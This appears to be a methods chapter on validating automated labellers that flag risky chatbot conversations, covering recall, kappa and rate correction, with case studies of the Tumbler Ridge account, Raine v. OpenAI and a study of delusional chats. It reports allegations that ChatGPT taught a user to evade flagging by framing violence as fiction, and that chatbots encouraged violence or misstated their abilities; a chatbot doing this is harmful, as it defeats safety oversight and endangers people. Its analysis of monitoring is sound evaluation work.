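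Suppose a reader marks a message about finding a new home for a dog "before Friday" as a sign of suicidal planning. Other messages about giving away pets or setting deadlines then move up the queue, including some that the original labeller scored too low for anyone to read. If the next ten turn out to be about moving house and the reader marks them as false alarms, the rest move back down.

Cormack and Grossman (2014) tested the method in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* by simulating eight legal reviews with documents that people had already judged. Active learning required significantly less reading to reach any given recall than methods in which the program played no part in choosing the training documents. Reading from the top of the ranking also generally gave better results than reading the documents the classifier was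 least certain about. This suits triage, because the documents used to train the program are also the ones reviewers most want to find.

The method can miss kinds of cases that are absent from its early examples. If the early positive examples all contain explicit statements, the classifier will rank similar conversations highest, and the last batches may contain nothing new even though many indirect statements remain at the bottom of the ranking. An empty batch therefore suggests that reviewers have exhausted one kind of case, but others may remain. A lawsuit also has a fixed collection, whereas a chatbot company receives new conversations every day, so its reviewers never reach a natural stopping point.

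### Reading a sample of what nobody read

The direct way to check for remaining cases is to read a random sample of the unread items. Lawyers call this an elusion test, where elusion is the share of unread items that contain the signal. Blair and Maron used the same idea when they had lawyers judge documents that the searches had not retrieved.

The test is simple but weak for rare signals. In the medium queue, the elusion is 150 in 988,665, or 0.015%. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged users takes 250 hours to read and has a 63% chance of containing no cases. If it contains none, the rule of three puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at about 3/n, which here is 0.1%, or 989 people. The labeller's recall could then be as low as 1,350 / (1,350 + 989), or 58%.

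The analyst can find missed cases much faster by sampling just below the threshold. The 20,060 users between the low and medium thresholds include 90 of the 150 missed cases, so a sample of 3,000 of these users would include about 13. These are mostly borderline cases, which may show that the threshold is too high. The analyst would not find a kind of statement that the labeller scores near zero this way, so some of the sample still has to come from the whole unread group.

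### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to refer the user to the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. CP24 (2026) quotes an OpenAI post that describes such reviewers as a small team trained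 on the company's policies, with the authority to ban accounts.

Less is public about what she wrote. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that she had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that she had discussed an attack on a famous real-world mall. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the material sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Corley let the company hide instructions for making weapons and one name, and gave the parties time to propose further redactions to the full logs.

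OpenAI has confirmed that its staff considered a referral. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the victims' lawyers go further in their complaints. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand.

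Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that political or public-relations concerns played no role. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the statement NPR quotes, he does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account recommended one.

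Whichever version is right, the automated stage flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, so a lower labeller threshold would not have changed the outcome for the first account. That outcome depended on the threshold for calling the police, which people applied and which has the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, OpenAI says that police involvement can distress young people and their families and may intrude on their privacy. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, calls the decision "a missed opportunity". Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, warns against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police.

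Knowing how this case ended makes the decision look easier than it was. To judge the threshold as a policy, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI closed in the same period and how many of their owners hurt anyone, and I have found no public figures on either. But if the reviewers did see a credible threat to real people, the argument from rarity is much weaker, because their job was to separate such cases from the harmless majority.

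It is also uncertain what a call would have achieved. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Police already knew about her mental health problems, and had removed guns from the home and later returned them. Another warning might therefore have made little difference, or the police might have been unusually well placed to understand it.

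After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but the company discovered this account only after the police had named her. Until then, because conversations were queued by account, a person reading only the second account would not have known about the first. Global News also relays Mother Jones's report that ChatGPT told her on the second account how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. A labeller that treats fiction as harmless would be easy to evade in this way, but one that ignores the difference between fiction and real intent would fill the queue with conversations from people writing novels.

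OpenAI argues that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The province and the school district say the full history has more than 29,000 messages and fills over 4,000 pages. The reports do not explain why the counts differ. Reading those pages would take about 84 hours, assuming 300 words a page, so any reviewer would probably have had to rely on excerpts.

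O'Leary writes that OpenAI changed its referral criteria "several months ago", before the shooting, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Under the new criteria, a user may pose a risk of imminent violence even if they never discuss the target, means and timing in a conversation. She says OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence.

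The phrase "if it were discovered today" matters because new criteria don't affect a case that reviewers have already closed unless someone goes back to it. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any such review of earlier bans. After a change like this, it would make sense to reread the cases that came closest to the old threshold, since reviewers have already found them and there would be few of them compared with new traffic.

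Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn is a separate question. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 allowed but did not require the company to share data with authorities to protect the public. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss 41 lawsuits, arguing in part that psychotherapists' duty to act on a patient's credible threats does not apply to it. The December order decided only what the public may see, not whether the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

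### The flags alleged in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson, the law firm that represents both the Raines and the Tumbler Ridge families, connects the cases in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, because the Raine complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

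The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. No court has ruled on whether these claims are accurate.

If these figures are accurate, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% would have removed 158 of the 181 messages from a queue of messages, but Adam's account would have been in a queue of accounts at either threshold. An account-level rule could also have used the rise in weekly flags, which can't be seen in any single message.

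OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. It has said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. Both this and the alleged flags could be true, since a program can flag a message while the chatbot replies with a helpline number. Neither shows whether anyone at OpenAI read the messages while he was alive.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post describing its human review process for users who plan to harm others. OpenAI said in the post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at that time, out of respect for users' privacy. Under that policy, even a reviewer who had opened Adam's account and recognised the danger would not have called the police.

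## How are automated labels validated, and how often are they wrong?

The reliability of the 377 flags alleged in the Raine case depends on how often the program that raised them is wrong. Analysts can measure such a program's error rate through validation, which compares its labels with human labels, but a badly designed validation can make a poor program look good.

### Designing the test

An analyst usually develops a labeller by comparing its labels with human ones, studying the disagreements and rewriting the prompt until most of them disappear. The labeller then does well on those items partly because the analyst fitted it to them. Suppose an analyst tests 20 versions of a prompt on the same 50 conversations, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If the versions make independent errors, the best of them will score about 90% by chance.

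The final version therefore needs to be tested on conversations that weren't used to develop it. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which classified what people did with chatbots by categories from labour economics, had separate sets for development and validation. The labeller agreed with the human consensus about equally well on both, a good sign that the researchers had not fitted it to quirks of the development set.

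Raters should also choose their own label before they see the machine's. Someone who knows that the program flagged a borderline message can easily find a reason to agree. The sample should mix flagged and unflagged items, because raters can guess a hidden label if the program flagged everything they are given.

An analyst who weights the unflagged items correctly can also use them to estimate recall. Suppose a labeller flags 2,000 of 100,000 messages, and raters read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged messages.

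| | In the corpus | Read | Contain the signal | Estimate for the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 200 | 2 (1%) | 980 |

The labeller caught about 1,200 of the 2,180 messages in the corpus that it should have flagged, a recall of 55%. Recall was 98% (120 of 122) among the messages that people read, but that sample included 1 in 10 flagged messages and only 1 in 490 unflagged ones, so it underrepresented the messages the labeller missed. Hicke and Tomlinson reweighted their sample for the same reason.

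Even the 55% is a loose estimate, because it depends on two messages. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged messages with the signal is about 0.3% to 3.6%, so recall could be between roughly 25% and 82%. Dubois and colleagues recommend that analysts exploring a corpus sample more heavily from rare but critical categories and look at cases close to a threshold. Analysts can do the same when validating labels, but they have to record how many items in the corpus each sampled item represents.

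A program that looks for many signals needs a separate validation result for each one. An average across signals can hide one that the program nearly always gets wrong, and a person who acts on a flag is relying on the signal that raised it.

An analyst who changes the model has to repeat the test. The old human labels are still valid unless the analyst has adjusted the prompt to fit them, in which case new ones are needed. Rerunning the program on transcripts that are already labeled costs very little.

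### 28 signals in 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, followed much of this advice in their March 2026 study of delusional conversations. They had 391,562 messages from 19 users, too many to label by hand, so they used a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They cut their initial list of 53 codes, their term for signals, to 28. Over three rounds, they labelled messages themselves, looked at where the model's labels differed from theirs, and revised the definitions.

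For each code, the model took one message and the three before it as input. It produced an explanation, a quotation of the relevant words and a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakably present). A score of 7 or more counted as a flag for most codes, but the cutoff was 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence and a few others.

For each code, the researchers sampled 10 messages that the model had marked and 10 at random, for a total of 560. Three raters judged each message without seeing the model's label. Agreement among the raters, measured with a version of kappa for three or more people, was 0.613. Kappa between the model and the majority of the raters was 0.566. The researchers call the two figures comparable.

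The raters all co-wrote the study and knew the rubric well, so outside raters might agree with one another less often. The results also differ greatly between the two halves of the sample.

| Part of the test | Messages | Flags confirmed | Flags rejected | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as matches | 280 | 164 | 86 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Random | 280 | 19 | 30 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
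| Both | 560 | 183 | 116 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The gap in recall comes from how the researchers chose the messages. They picked half of them because the model had marked them, so that half could contain hardly any misses. That half also supplied 166 of the 191 messages in which the raters found the signal, so the combined recall of 0.96 mostly reflects that half. Only the random half measures recall on messages chosen without the model. There, the model missed 6 of the 25 messages with the signal, and with so few cases the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 89%.

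The gap in precision is harder to explain. The messages chosen as matches came from the model's own flags, so the analyst did not inflate precision by adding positives found in some other way. If they were a random selection of those flags, about the same share should have been correct as in the random half. The random half contains mostly flags for common signals, but this difference in the mix of codes explains little of the gap, because weighting each code's precision by how often the model applied it still gives a little over 0.6, far above 0.39. Chance may explain part of the gap. The messages chosen as matches may also have been clearer cases than the model's usual flags, which would make the lower figure the better guide.

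In the random half, the model flagged 49 messages, about twice as many as the 25 in which the raters found the signal. Its accuracy there was 87%, lower than the 91% a program would have scored by never flagging anything.

### The results for each signal

These figures pool all 28 codes. The table shows how much the results vary across nine of them, with the majority of the raters as the reference.

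| Signal | Flagged | Confirmed | Missed | Kappa among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User feels isolated | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.93 |
| User has suicidal thoughts | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Chatbot claims to be sentient | 14 | 13 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot sums up what the user said | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0.38 |
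| Chatbot gives the user grand significance | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

For 10 of the 28 codes, the raters rejected more than half of the model's flags. One of these codes covers false claims about what the chatbot can do, such as ChatGPT's promise to Allan Brooks of a human review. The model applied this code to 83,342 messages, but the raters confirmed only 5 of the 14 flags they checked. With so small a sample, the precision could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%. The researchers report a kappa of 0.08 between the model and the raters for this code, but the counts in their appendix give 0.25.

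Some of the errors probably come from an unclear definition. The raters could hardly agree on when a chatbot gives a user grand significance, so the model's poor results on that label are unsurprising. But the raters were unanimous on 19 of the 20 messages they checked for facilitating violence, and the model was still wrong about 7 of the 10 it flagged.

This affects one of the study's most striking results, that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases. (One passage gives 17%, but elsewhere the study reports that figure as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.) People had confirmed every violent user message in this calculation but not the flags on the chatbot's replies, so the true share could be considerably lower. However, a flag on a reply to a confirmed violent message is probably more reliable than a flag on a message picked from anywhere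 in the logs.

The study counts 6,145 messages in the logs as dismissing counterevidence, but its test gives no information about this code's precision. The code's accuracy was 100%, the highest of any code, because the model flagged none of the 20 test messages at the cutoff of 9 and the raters found no examples either. The researchers probably raised the cutoff after they drew the sample, which would explain why the model flagged none of the 10 messages they had chosen as matches. If they raised it after seeing the raters' answers, these messages were no longer an independent test of the code.

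Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check. The evidence better supports the second use, because an estimate that is twice the true rate is misleading even as a broad statistic, unless the analyst corrects it.

### Checking every serious flag

Two of the researchers read every message flagged for the two most serious user signals, rather than relying on the sample, and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%), and used only the confirmed messages in their analysis. Without this check, they would have overstated the number of messages expressing violent thoughts by more than 60%.

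In the 560-message test, the raters had confirmed 8 of 10 flags for each of these codes, which was close to the final figure for suicidal thoughts but well above the one for violence. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true precision of about 49% to 94%, so the test was consistent with the full check but too imprecise to replace it. Reading all 214 messages at two minutes each would take one person about seven hours, which is little time to spend on getting these counts right.

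The full check covered only flagged messages, so it did not measure how many suicidal messages the model missed. The test adds little evidence on this because it included only 10 random messages for that code. None contained a suicidal statement, but a sample that small cannot rule out that a quarter of all unflagged messages do. The figure of 69 is therefore best understood as a minimum.

### What the model misread

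Moore and colleagues published examples of disagreements for the codes with the lowest agreement. In one, a chatbot pleaded with a user to "Put the knife down if you can". The model labeled this as discouraging violence against others, though the user seems to have been the one in danger. It flagged "Roger that, Commander Data" as an expression of friendship. It also flagged a passage about bringing people back from the dead as encouraging suicide, and one of the three raters agreed.

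The model had persistent trouble distinguishing role-play from sincere statements. The researchers revised their instructions many times to reduce these errors, and they acknowledge that some remain. Role-play can also become sincere over time. One participant was writing a screenplay with the chatbot, grew attached to a recurring character, had the chatbot play that character, and developed romantic feelings for it. In a history like this, a declaration of love could be dialogue early on and sincere later, and the three preceding messages might look the same in both cases.

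The raters saw the same three messages as the model, so the test could not detect errors caused by missing context. Detecting those errors would require raters who see more of the conversation than the model does.

In other examples the raters seem to have been wrong. A chatbot told a user that it could "feel your feet on the Earth", and two of the three raters did not count this as misrepresenting its abilities, though the researchers later thought it probably was. In another case, the model flagged a chatbot for summing up the user's words. All three raters rejected the flag, but the researchers concluded that the model may have been right. Some of the 116 rejected flags were therefore probably correct, which would make the model's precision somewhat better than 0.61. But reviewing only disagreements misses cases where the model and the raters made the same mistake, so it tends to raise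 the model's score.

### Testing on other people's conversations

Moore and colleagues tested their labeller on the messages they were studying. In their 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers instead tested their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection they could read without exposing any ChatGPT customer. They used automated tools to categorise the ChatGPT conversations and did not read users' messages, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

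The researchers chose their prompts and models using 46 messages, then tested most of the classifiers on 149 others. Three people labelled each of these 149 messages, and their most common answer was the reference label.

| What the classifier decides | Kappa between two people | Kappa between the model and the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a message concerns work | 0.66 | 0.83 |
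| Whether the user is asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| The topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Whether the user seems satisfied | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The researchers also examined the direction of the errors for the classifiers that performed reasonably well. The model was somewhat more likely than people to label a message as a request to do a task rather than answer a question. This would lower the measured share of asking, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the study's finding that asking is very common. The model also assigned too few messages to technical help and self-expression and too many to practical guidance, so the published shares for those topics deserve more caution.

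People could barely agree on whether a user was satisfied, so human labels were a poor standard for that classifier. The researchers instead compared its labels with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that some users give. In about 60,000 cases, messages that followed a thumbs-up were 9.5 times as likely to be labelled satisfied as dissatisfied. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally common. The classifier therefore provides some information about satisfaction, but it does no better than chance at recognising users who said they were unhappy.

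The design protects users' privacy, but it assumes that a classifier that works on WildChat also works on ChatGPT. As the first section described, WildChat's users and conversations are unusual. The human raters also saw only the user's final message and a one-sentence, model-written summary of the messages before it, not the chatbot's reply. A wrong summary could mislead all three raters in the same way.

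Other researchers have since applied published classifiers to conversations from new users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used OpenAI's categories for topics and intent, and Anthropic's for whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. To save money, they labelled each conversation once, using its first five exchanges to determine the topic. OpenAI had labelled individual messages, and this difference alone would have justified testing the classifiers again.

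Every classifier was checked against human labels. For the classifier that identifies a conversation's purpose, kappa was 0.82 on 194 hand-labelled items. The most common error was labelling personal use as work, which happened 15 times. Unless errors in the other direction offset these, they would raise the share of work in that sample by almost eight percentage points. An economist measuring how much people use ChatGPT for work would want to know about this possible bias as well as the kappa.

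*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reuses OpenAI's prompts and categories without a new manual check, on the grounds that earlier researchers had already validated them. This is more defensible than usual because the Australian conversations come from WildChat, which OpenAI also used for its test. But OpenAI tested the prompts with a particular model, and even then kappa for topics was only 0.56.

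### A noisy classifier in an experiment

A classifier that makes many errors can still show that two groups differ, depending on how the errors are distributed. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues gave 162 people a chatbot to work with, describing it to some as better than it was and to others as worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then labelled each user message as directive ("Try again") or collaborative, meaning that the user built on what the chatbot had written. In one of the three tasks, inventing funny acronyms, people who expected little from the chatbot sent more collaborative messages.

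Three people checked 100 of the 3,171 messages, a sample balanced across the tasks and the classifier's two labels. Kappa was 0.51 among the three reviewers but only 0.27 between the classifier and their majority label. By task, the classifier's kappa was 0.20 for an image task, 0.22 for the acronyms and 0.40 for writing a job application. The main result came from one of the tasks on which the classifier did poorly.

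Morabito and colleagues argue that these errors don't undermine the result. The classifier did not know what each person had been told about the chatbot, so they conclude that its error rates were the same in all groups and could only make a real difference look smaller. If the error rates were the same, the rest of the argument is correct. Suppose 20% of one group's messages and 40% of another's are truly collaborative, and in both groups the classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly adds 20% of the directive ones. It then reports 32% and 44%, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to 12.

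However, hiding the groups from the classifier doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because the groups wrote different kinds of messages. In the acronym task, people with high expectations sent short messages and people with low expectations sent longer ones. A classifier might mistake long directive messages for collaborative ones more often than short ones. Suppose 30% of each group's messages are collaborative and the classifier labels 80% of those correctly, but it also mislabels directive messages as collaborative, 10% of them in the high-expectation group and 30% in the low-expectation group. The measured rates of collaboration would be 31% and 45%, a 14-point difference, even though the true rates are equal.

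Morabito and colleagues also ran the classifier three times on each message and used the majority label. This removes some random variation, but a model that tends to mislabel long messages as collaborative will usually do so all three times. Having people label enough messages from each group to compare error rates would be a better check. Another of the study's measures, calculated without a language model, does support the result. People with low expectations submitted acronyms that were less similar to the chatbot's own wording.

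### Is it enough to agree as well as people do?

Researchers often defend a labeller by saying that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Karnam and colleagues report that their human raters agreed 83.8% of the time on average and that the model's accuracy was 76.8%. They conclude that the labelling was almost as hard for people as for the model. Morabito and colleagues, whose program scored the quality of what participants produced, call human agreement the practical ceiling for such a program on subjective questions.

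There is something to this, since no program can match raters who contradict one another. But the comparison usually sets the program against a majority or an average, and that is an easier target than a single person. Suppose two answers are equally common, and each rater independently gives the right one with probability q. Then

kappa between two raters = (2q − 1)²

Suppose two labels are equally common, and raters each choose the right one 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two such raters would have a kappa of 0.64 with each other. The majority of three would be right 97.2% of the time, because two correct raters outvote one who is wrong. A fourth, equally accurate rater would have a kappa of about 0.76 with that majority. A program that scores 0.64 against the majority is therefore worse than a typical rater, even though its score equals the kappa between two individual raters.

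The same rough calculation changes how the studies above compare. An extra rater in OpenAI's test would score about 0.72 on asking, doing or expressing, so the model's 0.74 is about as good as a person's. In the study of delusional conversations, an extra rater would score about 0.73, so the model's 0.57 no longer looks comparable to a person's. For Morabito and colleagues' message classifier, an extra rater would score about 0.63, compared with the classifier's 0.27. The extra-rater scores are only approximate because real labels are not always evenly split and raters' errors are not independent. An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing the program with each rater separately, or by checking whether agreement falls when the program is added as another rater.

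Averaging across tasks can also make an automated scorer appear to match people. Morabito and colleagues' quality scorer had an average correlation of 0.301 with the human scores, nearly the same as the 0.298 between people. But it did better than people on the image task (0.58 against 0.39) and worse on the other two. It could exceed the agreement between people, the supposed ceiling, because its target was the average of three people's scores.

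A more basic objection is that agreement measures how often two raters differ, but not in what way. For example, if 100 of 1,000 conversations contain a suicidal statement, three labellers that each get 40 conversations wrong will agree with the correct labels equally often, even if they make different kinds of errors.

| | Missed | False flags | Agreement with the reference | Kappa | Apparent prevalence |
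|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 20 | 20 | 96% | 0.78 | 10% |
| Labeller B | 40 | 0 | 96% | 0.73 | 6% |
| Labeller C | 0 | 40 | 96% | 0.81 | 14% |

The three labellers are equally accurate and have similar kappas, but they make different errors. Labeller A happens to give the right prevalence, labeller B misses 40 people who may be in danger, and labeller C misses nobody but gives reviewers 40 extra conversations to read. If a human reviewer made errors like A's, replacing that person with B would be unsafe in a search for people at risk.

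A single program that mislabels one kind of message does so throughout the corpus, so labelling more conversations doesn't average the error out. Ten human reviewers make different mistakes, so a kind of message that one of them mislabels may reach another who labels it correctly.

High agreement cannot show that the remaining errors are harmless. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* reports a kappa of 0.74 between its automated labeller and the human consensus, and takes this as a sign of real ambiguity in the task, not systematic error. But kappa can't distinguish between the two. If most of the disagreements were leisure conversations that the labeller marked as work, kappa could still be 0.74, and the estimated share of work conversations would be too high. Checking for this bias requires listing which labels the labeller and the people gave when they differed.

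In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues used simulated users to challenge the answers of 14 language models. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then judged whether each reply maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the original claim. Its agreement with a human expert (kappa 0.52) was almost the same as the agreement between two experts (0.54). The researchers think this suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between categories.

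They also looked only at the replies on which both experts agreed, where ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for the judge's errors. The two experts had both labelled 100 replies and agreed on 69 of them. The judge gave the experts' answer on just 44.9% of those 69, so it contradicted both experts on about 38. That agreement rate is surprisingly low, since the judge had agreed with the first expert on 70.9% of a larger sample of 320, and the replies in the smaller sample may have been unusually difficult. On the other three questions that the judge answered about each reply, it matched the experts' shared answer in 84–96% of cases.

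When the researchers merged the four categories into two, keeping the claim and dropping it, the judge matched the experts' shared answer 85.2% of the time. Their finding that models kept their claim in some form in about 83% of replies is therefore fairly well supported. The finding that 65% kept it unchanged depends on telling unchanged claims from changed ones, which the judge did badly.

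## How can a rate be estimated from imperfect labels?

A labeller's mistakes distort any rate calculated from its flags. An analyst who knows how often the labeller makes each kind of mistake can remove the distortion with simple algebra, at least for common signals.

Let p be the share of items that the labeller flags. As before, π is prevalence, r is recall and s is specificity. The labeller flags a share r of the items with the signal and a share 1 − s of the items without it, so

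p = rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)

The gap between the flagged share and the true rate is the false flags minus the misses:

p − π = (1 − s)(1 − π) − (1 − r)π

False positives and false negatives cancel out at only one prevalence, which is about 4.8% for a labeller with 80% recall and 99% specificity. This labeller flags 1.8% of items if the true rate is 1%, and 16.8% if the true rate is 20%. Most signals that people look for in transcripts are rare, so the flagged share is usually too high.

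If a labeller's errors bias the estimated rate, a larger corpus makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a labeller that judged whether answers were correct, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 70%. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. The usual 95% confidence interval around the share of answers labelled correct almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel. An interval that allowed for the labeller's errors, estimated from 200 human labels, contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

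### The Rogan–Gladen correction

To get from the flagged share to the true rate, collect the terms that contain π:

p = (r + s − 1)π + (1 − s)

Then solve for π:

π = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. The numerator subtracts the flags the labeller would raise if no item contained the signal. The denominator, Youden's J, is the rate at which the labeller flags items with the signal minus the rate at which it flags items without it. If J is zero, the labeller flags both kinds equally often, so its flags contain no information about the signal.

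The random half of Moore and colleagues' test of their labeller for delusional conversations provides an example. Among 280 messages, the model correctly flagged 19, wrongly flagged 30, missed 6 and correctly left 225 unflagged. It therefore flagged 17.5%, while the raters found the signal in 8.9%. Recall was 19/25, or 76%, and specificity was 225/255, or 88.2%, so the corrected rate is

(0.175 + 0.882 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.882 − 1) = 0.057 / 0.642 ≈ 8.9%

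Recall and specificity came from the same 280 messages as the raters' figure, so the formula has to return that figure. This match is therefore not evidence that the correction works.

The correction becomes useful when the analyst applies those error rates to messages that nobody has labelled. If the model flagged 17.5% of a very large new batch, the estimate would again be 8.9%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 15% by Lee and colleagues' method. The interval is wide mostly because the specificity is uncertain.

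Even this is only an illustration, because the 280 messages pool 10 random ones for each of 28 signals. The 8.9% is an average over signals as different as suicidal thoughts and a chatbot summarizing the user's words. Each signal has its own recall and specificity, and 10 random messages are far too few to estimate either.

Counting the raters' labels directly gives a narrower interval for the 280 messages, about 6% to 13%. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming that the analyst can either use a fixed number of human labels to measure the labeller's errors or simply count them. If recall and specificity both equal q, and there are many human labels, the correction is more precise only when the true rate lies in the range

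1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

A labeller that is right 90% of the time gives a better estimate than a plain human count only if the signal occurs in 17% to 83% of conversations. For one that is right 99% of the time, the range starts at about 1%, so it does worse than the human count if the signal occurs in one conversation in 1,000. A labeller that is right less than about 85% of the time never does better. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models on human preferences between chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough to beat the human count. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

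### When the signal is rare

Suppose a labeller with a recall of 80% flags 0.2% of messages. The corrected rate depends on its specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% |
| 99.95% | 0.19% |
| 99.9% | 0.13% |
| 99.8% | 0 |
| 99.7% | −0.13% |

A change of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity can move the estimate from one message in 800 to none. Recall matters much less. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate at 99.9% specificity would rise only from 0.13% to 0.17%.

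To measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 15,000 messages that lack the signal. At two minutes each, this would take 500 hours, and the corrected rate could still be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.19%.

Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero, because a rate can't be negative. Such a zero means that false flags could account for everything the labeller found, but the flagged messages may well include real cases.

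*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. It cites epidemiological work from 2003 showing that the corrected figure can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

### Comparing two chatbots

The correction can also exaggerate a difference between two groups. Suppose two chatbots each flatter the user in 20% of their replies, and a labeller catches 80% of the flattery from both. Its specificity is 95% for chatbot A but only 85% for chatbot B, which writes more warmly. It therefore flags 20% of A's replies and 28% of B's. An analyst who applies the error rates measured on A's replies to both chatbots gets corrected rates of 20% for A and 31% for B. The correction divides the false difference of 8 points by A's J of 0.75, which increases it to 11 points.

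Fiedler found a real case of this when other language models judged exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers, hardly better than guessing, and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models made the more accurate model look clearly less accurate.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference in J. This takes more human labels than sharing them across models, but an analyst can't tell whether sharing is safe without measuring J separately at least once. The same applies to comparisons between two years, two languages or two groups of users.

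### Weighting human labels by score band

Another approach makes no assumption about the labeller's accuracy. The analyst divides the corpus into bands by the labeller's score, has people label a random sample from each band, and weights the results by the size of the bands:

π̂ = Σ (N_b / N) × π̂_b

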